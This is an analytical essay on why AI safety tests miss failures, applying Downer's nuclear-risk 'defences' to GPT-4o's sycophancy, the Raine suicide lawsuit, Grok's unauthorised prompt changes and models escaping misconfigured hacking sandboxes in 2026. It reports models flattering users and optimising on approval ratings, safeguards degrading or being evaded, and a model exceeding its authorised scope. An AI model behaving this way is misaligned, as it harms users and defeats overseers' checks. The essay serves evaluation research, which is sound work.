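Leaving misconduct out of a risk assessment is most serious when the claimed risk is very low. Suppose equipment faults would cause a severe accident every 100,000 years, and misconduct would cause one every 10,000 years. Together they would cause 11 accidents per 100,000 years, so an assessor who leaves out misconduct underestimates the risk by a factor of eleven. If equipment faults caused an accident every 100 years, leaving out the same misconduct would change the rate by only about 1%.

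Even perfectly obedient staff would run into trouble, because no rulebook covers every situation. The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that the operators at Three Mile Island, whom investigators blamed for the accident, had responded rationally to ambiguous rules and information.

In a 2012 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, James Acton and Mark Hibbs argued more hopefully that the Fukushima accident was preventable and had not revealed an unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power. Downer replies that any particular crime could also have been avoided, but nobody concludes that a society can eliminate crime. Acton and Hibbs may be right about Fukushima, but a regulator also needs to know how often preventable accidents will happen.

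### The redemption defence

Some of the failings were not unique to Japan. Fukushima's operators had little guidance for an extreme emergency, and American plants had neglected their own guidance too. Downer observes that when commentators could no longer blame local misconduct, they argued that the problem could be fixed. This is the redemption defence, the claim that the assessment was flawed but has now been fixed. It is hard to reconcile with the compliance defence, because an assessment cannot have been both sound and in need of repair on the same point.

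The case for redemption is that engineers learn from disasters. The European Union announced that it would reassess all its reactors. The American regulator found that its assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and began to revise those assessments. Collins reports that in Britain the reviews led to substantial improvements, including a permanent stock of mobile pumps and generators.

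Downer questions whether all the promised repairs took place. The American regulator licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply what it had learned from Fukushima, and its chairman voted against the decision for that reason. In March 2012, the regulator issued orders that were "immediately effective" but gave operators until the end of 2016 to comply.

Even a completed repair fixes only the fault that the accident revealed. Experts can show that they now take tsunamis more seriously, but not that their assessment is free of other serious errors. Safety margins help when an estimate is slightly wrong, such as when a chance put at one in ten million is really one in nine million. They help little when the calculation leaves out an event entirely, which can make the estimate wrong by orders of magnitude. The lead author of a 2011 study for the American regulator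 claimed that a dam failure upstream of a nuclear plant was hundreds of times more likely than the tsunami that hit Japan.

Such a repair is also hard to confirm from operating experience. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below one per 100,000 reactor-years would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 750 years with 400 reactors. Airliners became reliable through repeated failure and repair, but Downer notes that this took thousands of accidents, which would be unacceptable for reactors.

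### The judgement that a test resembles the world

The four defences are available after almost any failure because no test is identical to the situation it represents. The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued that engineers can apply a test result to real use only if they judge that the test and the use are alike in the ways that matter. Every test resembles real use in some ways and differs in others, and the result does not show which differences are important.

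Donald MacKenzie's history of American nuclear missiles describes a dispute over whether test flights showed how accurate the missiles would be in a war. The military tested them by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics said that accuracy on one route was poor evidence of accuracy on the other, while defenders of the missiles judged that the difference was manageable. Neither side could settle the dispute with a test on the wartime route, because that would have meant firing missiles at the Soviet Union.

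The sociologist Harry Collins described a related difficulty in science, which he called the experimenter's regress. When a second team repeats an experiment and gets a different result, scientists must decide whether it really was the same experiment, done competently. One way to tell is to check whether it gave the correct result, but this is circular because the correct result is what they disagree about.

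Engineers can still base these judgements on evidence. They can study how gravity varies along a missile's route, and the makers of the pharmacy chatbot Galen can compare their test questions with what customers ask. But people tend to look harder for differences between tests and real use after something has gone wrong. If Galen's engineers called their questions realistic before the launch and unrealistic after a customer went to hospital, they should be able to name what they learned in between. Otherwise they had no good basis for one of the two judgements.

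### Does Downer ask too much?

Collins, the nuclear engineer, replied to Downer in a 2015 essay, later published on a personal blog. He argues that every engineering failure is a failure of the assessment behind it, and that society responds by improving its bridges and dams. In 1975, the Banqiao dam in China collapsed after about 1,000 millimetres of rain fell in a day, when its engineers had reportedly planned for 300. By Collins's figures, the collapse of that dam and others nearby killed an estimated 230,000 people, and China rebuilt Banqiao. He asks why nuclear engineers should face a harsher rule, and thinks it unfair to treat inquiries and repairs as excuses.

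Collins is right that an inquiry has to come before an improvement, and that Downer's labels can make an honest investigation sound evasive. But Downer also calls it vital to investigate errors and learn from them. He mainly objects to governments that treat the calculated risk as a fact and so see little need to prepare for a meltdown. Collins replies that British nuclear sites hold at least 35 emergency exercises a year, though he concedes that the improvements after Fukushima were a tacit admission that earlier arrangements had not been robust enough.

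The two largely agree on the numbers. Collins does not believe anyone can calculate a risk as low as one in a million reactor-years, because nobody can list every way a plant might fail. He guesses the limit is around one in 10,000, so even the one in 100,000 figure would be too low to calculate. He still values the method because it identifies dangerous sequences of faults and helps engineers decide how many pumps and valves a plant needs. An assessment can help find weaknesses even if it does not reliably measure the total risk.

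Other risk analysts defend the method on similar grounds, though not in reply to Downer. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) argued that it complements traditional safety methods and needs peer review. Slides from Lloyd's Register Consulting quote his frustration with people who do not understand a "risk informed (not based)" approach, in which the calculation is only one input to a decision. The American regulator, the NRC, adopted a similar policy in 1995, under which it would use the calculations alongside fixed engineering rules and defence in depth (several layers of protection in case one fails).

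Regulators do not always work this way, so much of Downer's criticism still applies. He quotes the same regulator's 2004 advice to its staff to avoid telling the public "I cannot guarantee" or that life offers no guarantees. When experts discuss uncertainty among themselves but leave it out in public, they encourage people to rely on the number. Some safety specialists also doubt the method's value. In *How safe is safe?*, a message to other safety specialists, Alexander (2013) summarised a paper by colleagues as finding many big claims for the method's value and "precious little evidence to support them".

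### A defence can be true

Downer's four labels describe what people argue after a failure, without implying that the arguments are false. Sometimes the failure really was outside the assessment's scope, other assessments were better, an operator broke the rules, or engineers fixed the fault, so dismissing all such explanations would be as careless as accepting them all.

An assessment's credibility after a failure depends on whether anyone can check the explanation using evidence other than the failure itself. Suppose Galen has recommended a dangerous dose for a child.

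- If the pharmacy chain says that its test covered only adults, outsiders can read what it announced before the launch. A limit that the chain stated in advance is much more credible than one it discovered afterwards.
- If another pharmacy says that its own chatbot is different, it can put the same question, and others like it, to that chatbot.
- If the chain blames an engineer who ran the test with the wrong settings, someone else can run it correctly on the same version of Galen. If the original questions now expose the problem, the test was sound. If Galen passes again, the engineer's mistake does not explain the failure.
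- If the chain says that it has fixed the test, it can try the new test on the old version of Galen, which it knows to be unsafe, and look for related failures that the repair did not specifically target.

A true defence also limits what the chain can claim afterwards. If the test never covered children, the chain cannot cite that test as evidence that Galen is safe for children. If the result depended on correct settings, the chain has to show that it used those settings the next time. And if the other pharmacy's chatbot is too different for Galen's failure to be evidence against it, Galen's successes are not evidence for it either.

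## Why did OpenAI's tests miss the sycophancy of GPT-4o?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that it also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice.

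OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday and monitored the response over the weekend. By Sunday, the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, blamed training that focused too much on short-term feedback, but did not explain how the update had got through testing. A longer account on 2 May described the tests with unusual candour. It gave three reasons why OpenAI missed the problem but did not clearly separate them, although each calls for a different fix.

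### What the checks showed

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gave no separate result |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
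| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI uses red teaming and tests for severe risks mainly on its most advanced models and on risky new products. It expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

### How user ratings may have encouraged flattery

After the initial training of a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI trains it to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI also decides how much each signal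 counts.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the pharmacy chain trains Galen with one signal from pharmacists and another from customer ratings. A customer proudly describes a remedy he invented for his backache. One answer explains that it probably won't work, and another congratulates him. The pharmacists' signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the customer signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

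If the pharmacists' signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer scores 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering answer scores 0.70. The pharmacists prefer the honest answer as much as before, but training now favours the flattering one. With these scores, this happens once customer ratings make up more than about 43% of the reward.

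Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that it was too easy for GPT-4o to score well on those predictions. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT users usually rate answers to their own prompts, so they are not impartial judges.

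The ratings may not have been the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. It did not report retraining the model without the new ratings signal, which would have tested more directly how much the signal mattered.

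The A/B test was also less useful because OpenAI measured user satisfaction with the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used to train the update. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have improved its A/B test results.

### A missing test

OpenAI admitted that none of its release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring (copying a user's attitudes or manner) and emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

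The omission is hard to excuse because OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a problem. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had a section on avoiding it. Lambert notes that outside researchers had also been studying it for some time.

The fix is to write a sycophancy test, run it on every update, and decide beforehand what result would stop a launch. But the lack of a test explains the failure only if the test would have found the problem. Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, questioned whether it would have in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). OpenAI could find out by running its new test on the update it withdrew. If the update passed, the company would need a better test.

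### Tests that were too narrow

OpenAI tested personality and chat performance, but the sycophantic model did well on those tests. The company concluded that its fixed question sets were not broad or deep enough, and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause, but sycophancy can harm a user who has no bad intentions, such as one who asks whether quitting his job is a good idea.

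Adding a separate sycophancy test would not fix these weaknesses. If the next update made ChatGPT cold or needlessly hostile, it might score very well on the new test while the old personality tests missed the problem again. Fixing the old tests requires longer, more varied conversations and measures beyond user approval.

Lambert explains that memory makes testing difficult. ChatGPT can behave differently depending on what it has stored about a user, so testers have to invent users with different histories, and they cannot cover everyone. For example, a model that answers a new user sensibly may give a worse answer to someone who has told it for six months that he plans to become a prophet.

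### An overruled warning

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI considered whether to withhold the update because of these subjective impressions alone, when the evaluations and the A/B test looked good. It launched the update given the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

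The testers' warning had reached the people deciding whether to launch, so the failure was in their decision. The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers because of the numbers. New tests would not have prevented this, because a company can overrule those too. The fix is a rule for when testers object, such as requiring the company to find out why they are uneasy before it launches. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week to find out, without abandoning the update.

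In OpenAI's defence, the warning was vague. Lambert writes that models that feel odd are common in AI development, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. If testers have doubts about nearly every update, their doubts are weak evidence against any particular one. OpenAI had released only five major updates of GPT-4o since May 2024, so it had few past cases to compare.

But the favourable A/B result was also weak evidence against sycophancy. Suppose 90% of normal updates and 95% of sycophantic ones do well with users. A good result then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which very slightly favours sycophancy. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of normal ones, their unease has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it is much stronger evidence. These percentages are invented, but OpenAI did not need exact figures to see that users might like flattery.

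### Does OpenAI test only for problems it has already named?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that OpenAI tests for particular problems but does not look for worrying behaviour in general. He wanted the company to list everything that might soon go wrong and test for it, and to test whether a model breaks any of the rules in the Model Spec. He also wanted the expert testers to have something close to a veto.

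In its account, OpenAI conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything". It said it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch, but that real use helps it spot subtler problems such as changes in tone.

OpenAI is right that nobody can write a specific test for a problem nobody has imagined, but that does not excuse the lack of a test for sycophancy, which was in its own rulebook. The difficulty of anticipating problems is also a reason to take expert testers more seriously, because they can discover unexpected ones through open-ended conversation. When OpenAI overruled its testers, it disregarded one of its few checks for such problems.

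Relying on real use to reveal problems also means that users encounter them before the company fixes them. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within about three days of starting the rollout and soon reversed the update. The flattery was so blatant that people complained almost at once. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer, particularly if users liked it.

Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it did not rule out training on the ratings there or in its second account.

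Lambert attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to a simple error in training and evaluation. He says a surprising number of respected people in AI thought instead that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash, in which case the tests would not have missed anything the company wanted to find. But people who train model behaviour at several laboratories had told him that keeping users hooked was not among their immediate concerns. They have an interest in saying so, but the Model Spec shows that OpenAI had publicly committed to avoiding sycophancy.

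### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised a redemption of its testing, mainly through the following changes:

- Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- Treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.
- Give more weight to expert testers.
- Improve the fixed question sets and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
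- In some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release.
- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI added the missing sycophancy test within about three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering (lower is better). OpenAI also expanded its A/B tests beyond approval by measuring sycophancy in early tests of the fast version. Sycophancy was 69% lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

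These results are encouraging, but they do not answer Adler's question. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o and gave no score for the withdrawn April update, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new test would have caught it. The company also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same scorer graded the test, GPT-5 may partly have learned to get high scores from it, much as GPT-4o may have learned to get thumbs-ups.

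OpenAI has not regularly published results from its sycophancy test. Neither its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) nor its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI may still run one internally, but readers of those documents cannot tell whether sycophancy rose or fell.

OpenAI has since broadened its testing in related areas. In October 2025, it reported working with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Its standard checks before release now cover emotional reliance and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. By 2026, it was testing for these with simulated users whose messages depend on the model's previous answers. These changes address some of the narrowness of the 2025 tests, but a model can be sycophantic about a business plan without encouraging emotional dependence.

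OpenAI has also launched models that did worse on these new tests. Both versions of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the models they replaced, though the faster one did better than the version from August 2025. In tests with simulated users, 3.7% of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages broke the rules on emotional reliance, compared with 0.5% of its predecessor's. OpenAI said the difference was not statistically significant and that it had seen no increase in trials with real users. But if a sevenfold rise could be due to chance, the simulated test was too small or too variable to rule out a serious decline.

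Launching these models did not necessarily break OpenAI's promise to consider behaviour problems formally and block launches where necessary, since that does not mean every small decline must stop a release. To check whether the company kept the promise, outsiders would need to know how large a decline it had decided, before seeing the results, that it would accept.

The promise to communicate is easier to check, and OpenAI seems largely to have kept it. It published the declines in GPT-5.1's scores, and when it updated ChatGPT's models in August 2026, it issued a separate document, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before release, although partners may use a model differently from ordinary volunteers.

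Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that sycophancy remained a problem. Mowshowitz, giving one user's impression in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought that the fast version of GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but that it "still isn't great". Researchers who tested 11 AI models found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In their experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. The problem was therefore not confined to one bad update, although the averages do not show whether OpenAI's newer models are better than GPT-4o.

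### Did such behaviour ever block a launch?

OpenAI publishes system cards for models that it releases, so the cards cannot show whether sycophancy has ever stopped a launch. If an update failed a sycophancy test and OpenAI trained it further, the public might never hear about it.

OpenAI has since introduced alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended and can block even internal use of the model, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests described in the card check, for instance, whether a model respects restrictions and reports its work honestly. But a model that oversteps its instructions is a more obvious danger than one that flatters people. OpenAI's harder commitment was to stop a model that users like when its own testers have doubts.

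## When is the blame put on users, staff or the test set-up?

When OpenAI explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it admitted that its own tests had gaps. Developers also blame users who broke the rules, employees who changed something without permission, or testers who set up the test wrongly, without faulting the evaluation of the model. Most of these explanations are compliance defences. Responding to such defences after Fukushima, Downer argued that people predictably break rules, so assessors should allow for it. How well that argument works against an AI developer depends on what the developer could have foreseen and whether its tests left it out.

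### A user's misuse: the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his mental health struggles. He died by suicide in April 2025. In August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son and validated his plans. Fortune (2025), citing the lawsuit, reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes offered him crisis resources but often did not.

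OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, said that the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people towards help. Classifiers, programs that sort text by its content, were meant to block answers that broke the rules. But OpenAI conceded that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The classifiers had also let some content through because they rated it as less severe than it was.

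In its 25 November answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that, if Adam's death had a cause at all, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to it (quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms of use and worked around its filters. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

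Both statements can be true, since a user can work around a safeguard that is also weak. But they explain different failures. If safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, they can fail a user who never tries to evade them. Misuse can explain only the harmful answers that Adam got by evading a safeguard, and one would need the chat logs to identify those.

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot Galen gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of risky messages at the start of a conversation, but to 2% late in a long one. In a test of 1,000 single risky messages, the engineers would expect about one harmful answer, well within their limit of five. A customer who sends 100 risky messages late in a long conversation would have an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the answers are independent. Even if the rate stayed at 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%.

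### Was the misuse foreseeable?

"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word in OpenAI's answer. The company had been training its models to handle messages about suicide for two years, and its August post mentions stronger protections for minors, so it expected both suicidal users and young ones. There was also a public warning in October 2024, when a family sued over the chatbot service Character.AI. Their lawyers' petition to the court that later joined the ChatGPT cases describes this as the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company. Adam reportedly first told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts that December.

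The Raines argue in their complaint that the death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. A few weeks before its August post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the November filing "disturbing", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

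OpenAI has some reasonable points. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and Adam had told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. A company also cannot stop every determined user from getting round its filters. The defence is more plausible when a user hides what he is planning, but Adam's family says he had mentioned suicide more than 200 times. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable when people use factual information to commit crimes, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs dispute that the gunman's intentions were hidden. One of their suits claims that ChatGPT either failed to recognise the threat or was never properly designed to do so.

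The 100 referrals to help are also weaker evidence than they seem. Even if each one answered a different flagged message, more than 250 of the 377 could still have gone without a referral. This comparison is rough because the two sides may be counting different things. A referral also doesn't make the rest of an answer safe. If a test checked only whether ChatGPT recommended a hotline, an answer could have passed even if it also contained something dangerous.

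A court has to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death and whether OpenAI is liable. For the safety evaluation, it matters more how often ChatGPT gave answers that OpenAI had trained it not to give. OpenAI could win on causation even if ChatGPT repeatedly broke the company's rules, or lose because of a few answers that a good test would probably have missed.

### Did the evaluation assume short conversations?

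*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) faults the test set-up, saying that most evaluations test isolated responses although psychological harm usually develops over many messages. The researchers collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to serious harm, such as suicide, psychosis or anorexia. An AI model turned these into 2,160 scenarios with people of different ages and incomes, and wrote the users' messages so that each person's condition gradually worsened. Four models, including GPT-5, then replied.

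A second AI model rated 37% of the replies as making the situation worse. Every scenario was built around a developing crisis, so this figure isn't a harm rate for ordinary use. The model also rated each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could have missed harm that depended on context or given a bad rating to a reply that made sense in context. Still, the study shows that a developer can test long conversations before anyone gets hurt.

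OpenAI's later work supports the same conclusion. In October 2025, OpenAI created new evaluation sets for an update to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claimed that the update had cut responses falling short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. In its suicide-related tests, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%, and OpenAI put the new version's reliability in longer, harder conversations above 95%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI wrote and scored these tests itself. But if almost a quarter of the earlier version's answers fell short, a test of modest size could have found the weakness.

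OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI later tried giving ChatGPT short safety summaries as context, to help with risks that become clear only over time. In its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The company clearly thinks it can measure and improve a model's behaviour over a long period, which makes it harder to treat that behaviour as the user's responsibility.

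Adam's alleged misuse does not show that OpenAI's tests were sound. If the tests consisted mostly of short exchanges, OpenAI assumed that people would not return to a chatbot day after day. Many people do, and keeping a conversation going doesn't break any rule.

### Where the case stands

The public can only partly check OpenAI's explanation. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (November 2025), OpenAI complained that the lawsuit quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December, the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. That is to the family's credit, since complete transcripts could support either side.

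The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raine case with 11 others on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported joining the cases, while Adam's father opposed it. The judge stayed all 12 until a trial judge took charge of them. By 1 December, 33 joined lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general had brought their own suits in October.

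A central dispute in the joined cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. *Raine v. OpenAI* includes strict product liability claims, which require the family to show that ChatGPT was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would free it from this stricter standard. The answer also affects the argument about misuse, because product liability law generally holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen.

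### "That model has been discontinued"

Another of the lawsuits concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died on 12 February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication without a doctor's approval. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the case heartbreaking but defended the company by saying that she had used a model it had since discontinued. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after she died.

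Withdrawing a model does not show that its replacement lacks the same fault, though a newer model may well be safer, and OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5 was. OpenAI could support the defence by running the conversations from the lawsuits on its current models and publishing the results. It would also have to show that it had changed the testing that GPT-4o passed, since the same testers may have used the same methods to approve the replacement.

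One of the newer lawsuits also makes the defence harder to sustain. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family alleges that he began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, over a month after GPT-4o had left the consumer app. If they are right and he was using that app, a later model was involved.

Thirty-three lawsuits are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT causes harm. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, lawyers look for plaintiffs, and the allegations are unproven. But the suits make it harder for OpenAI to call similar cases in future unforeseeable. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues criticise treating each psychological harm as an isolated incident, because comparing the cases can show where the models fail.

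### Staff and surrounding software: Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to users who tag it in posts on the social network X. In May 2025, it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

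In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that it described as independent of the underlying language model. For about 16 hours, the update had made the bot more likely to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

xAI's May explanation is a compliance defence, because the company blamed an employee for breaking the rules. Its July explanation is closer to an interpretive defence. If xAI tested only the model, the test would not have covered a fault in the code around it.

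But people on X use a product that combines the model with a system prompt, code that selects which posts the model receives, and any filters on its replies. A developer can have good reasons to test the model separately, as Anthropic does when it leaves out the system prompt. The result then applies only to the model, and the developer needs another test before making the same claim about the product. The developer has to repeat that second test whenever someone changes the prompt or the code, even if the model stays the same.

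The surrounding code also can't fully explain the antisemitic replies in July, because it supplied the instructions and the users' posts, but the model generated the replies. xAI could test how much each contributed by giving the same instructions and posts to Grok's model and to several models from other companies. If nearly all of them produced similar replies, the code would be mostly to blame. If most of the others refused, there would also be something wrong with Grok's model, and an evaluation of it should have included hostile or careless instructions.

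xAI could have foreseen an unauthorised change by May 2025. In February, one of its founders had blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A company that has had one such change should expect another, and it can test its review process by having a trusted employee attempt a harmless one. The process fails if the change reaches the public without a second person's approval.

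The July update also casts doubt on the promises xAI made in May. If the update went through the stricter review, the review missed the problem. If the review applied only to prompts, xAI had guarded against a repeat of the last failure but not against a similar one caused by a code change. Either way, blaming the code shifts the fault from the model to the company's process for changing its product, which is part of what keeps users safe.

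### Test set-up: models that entered real systems in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. They attributed this to misconfiguration, in some cases at Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. Tests of hacking ability are supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation targets. If a test is misconfigured, the isolation is incomplete and the model can reach systems outside the sandbox.

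These incidents happened during tests, so they are not cases of a model passing a test and then misbehaving after deployment. But the organisations affected had not agreed to take part, and the difference between a test and real use hardly matters to them.

Misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real system, but not why the model entered it. Suppose a tester mistakenly tells a model that everything it can reach is part of an exercise, and the model attacks a real company's server that looks like any other target. The tester's mistake explains nearly all of what happened. If the model had instead been told to attack only certain machines, or had found clear signs that the server belonged to an outside company, and attacked it anyway, the tester would still have made a mistake, but the model would also have exceeded its authorised scope. It might do the same when working for a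 customer.

The incident supports any claim in a model's system card that the model is good at breaking into networks. But because the model crossed a clear limit, the incident is evidence against any claim that it stays within the limits its users set. If the testers measured that restraint only in sandboxes with no way out, they never tested whether the model would stay inside a sandbox it could leave.

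Repeating the test with the isolation repaired would not settle the matter either, because it would not show whether the model would leave if it could. A better test would give the model a clear limit and place a decoy beyond it that the tester owns and the model can enter without doing harm. The developer could then count how often the model crosses the limit, and vary how clearly the instructions state it to find out how much of the problem comes from ambiguity.

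Configuration errors are foreseeable, like rule-breaking at a power plant. People make them in every kind of computing, and they are especially bad in a sandbox for a model that is skilled at hacking. A testing plan therefore has to stay safe when someone makes a mistake. It needs a second barrier that does not depend on the first, and someone watching who can stop the test. When an outside contractor runs the test, the developer should still check both the contractor and the model, because it chose the contractor and supplied the model.

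### Does "an isolated mistake" survive several reports?

When three companies report misconfigured tests within three months, bad luck is a less likely explanation than when one does. It suggests either that these errors are common or that the companies' errors shared a cause. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose five developers run tests of this kind, and each independently has a 2% chance of such an incident over a few months. The chance that at least three have one is about 1 in 13,000. If each has a 30% chance, it is about 1 in 6.

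Irregular may be part of that common cause. If one contractor makes the same mistake for several clients, the clients' reports are not independent, and the calculation above exaggerates how widespread the problem is. Developers that used other contractors could then fairly argue that their own tests were less affected. But Irregular was involved in only some of the cases, so its mistakes cannot account for all of them. Sharing a contractor is also a risk, because a single error can affect several companies' evaluations.

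Several reports in one summer do not necessarily mean that several incidents happened that summer, because the first disclosure gave other developers a good reason to search their own records. The companies that searched and published what they found deserve credit for doing so. Some incidents may have gone unnoticed until somebody searched for them, so a developer that has reported none should say whether it has searched.

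## Can a model pass because it recognises the test?

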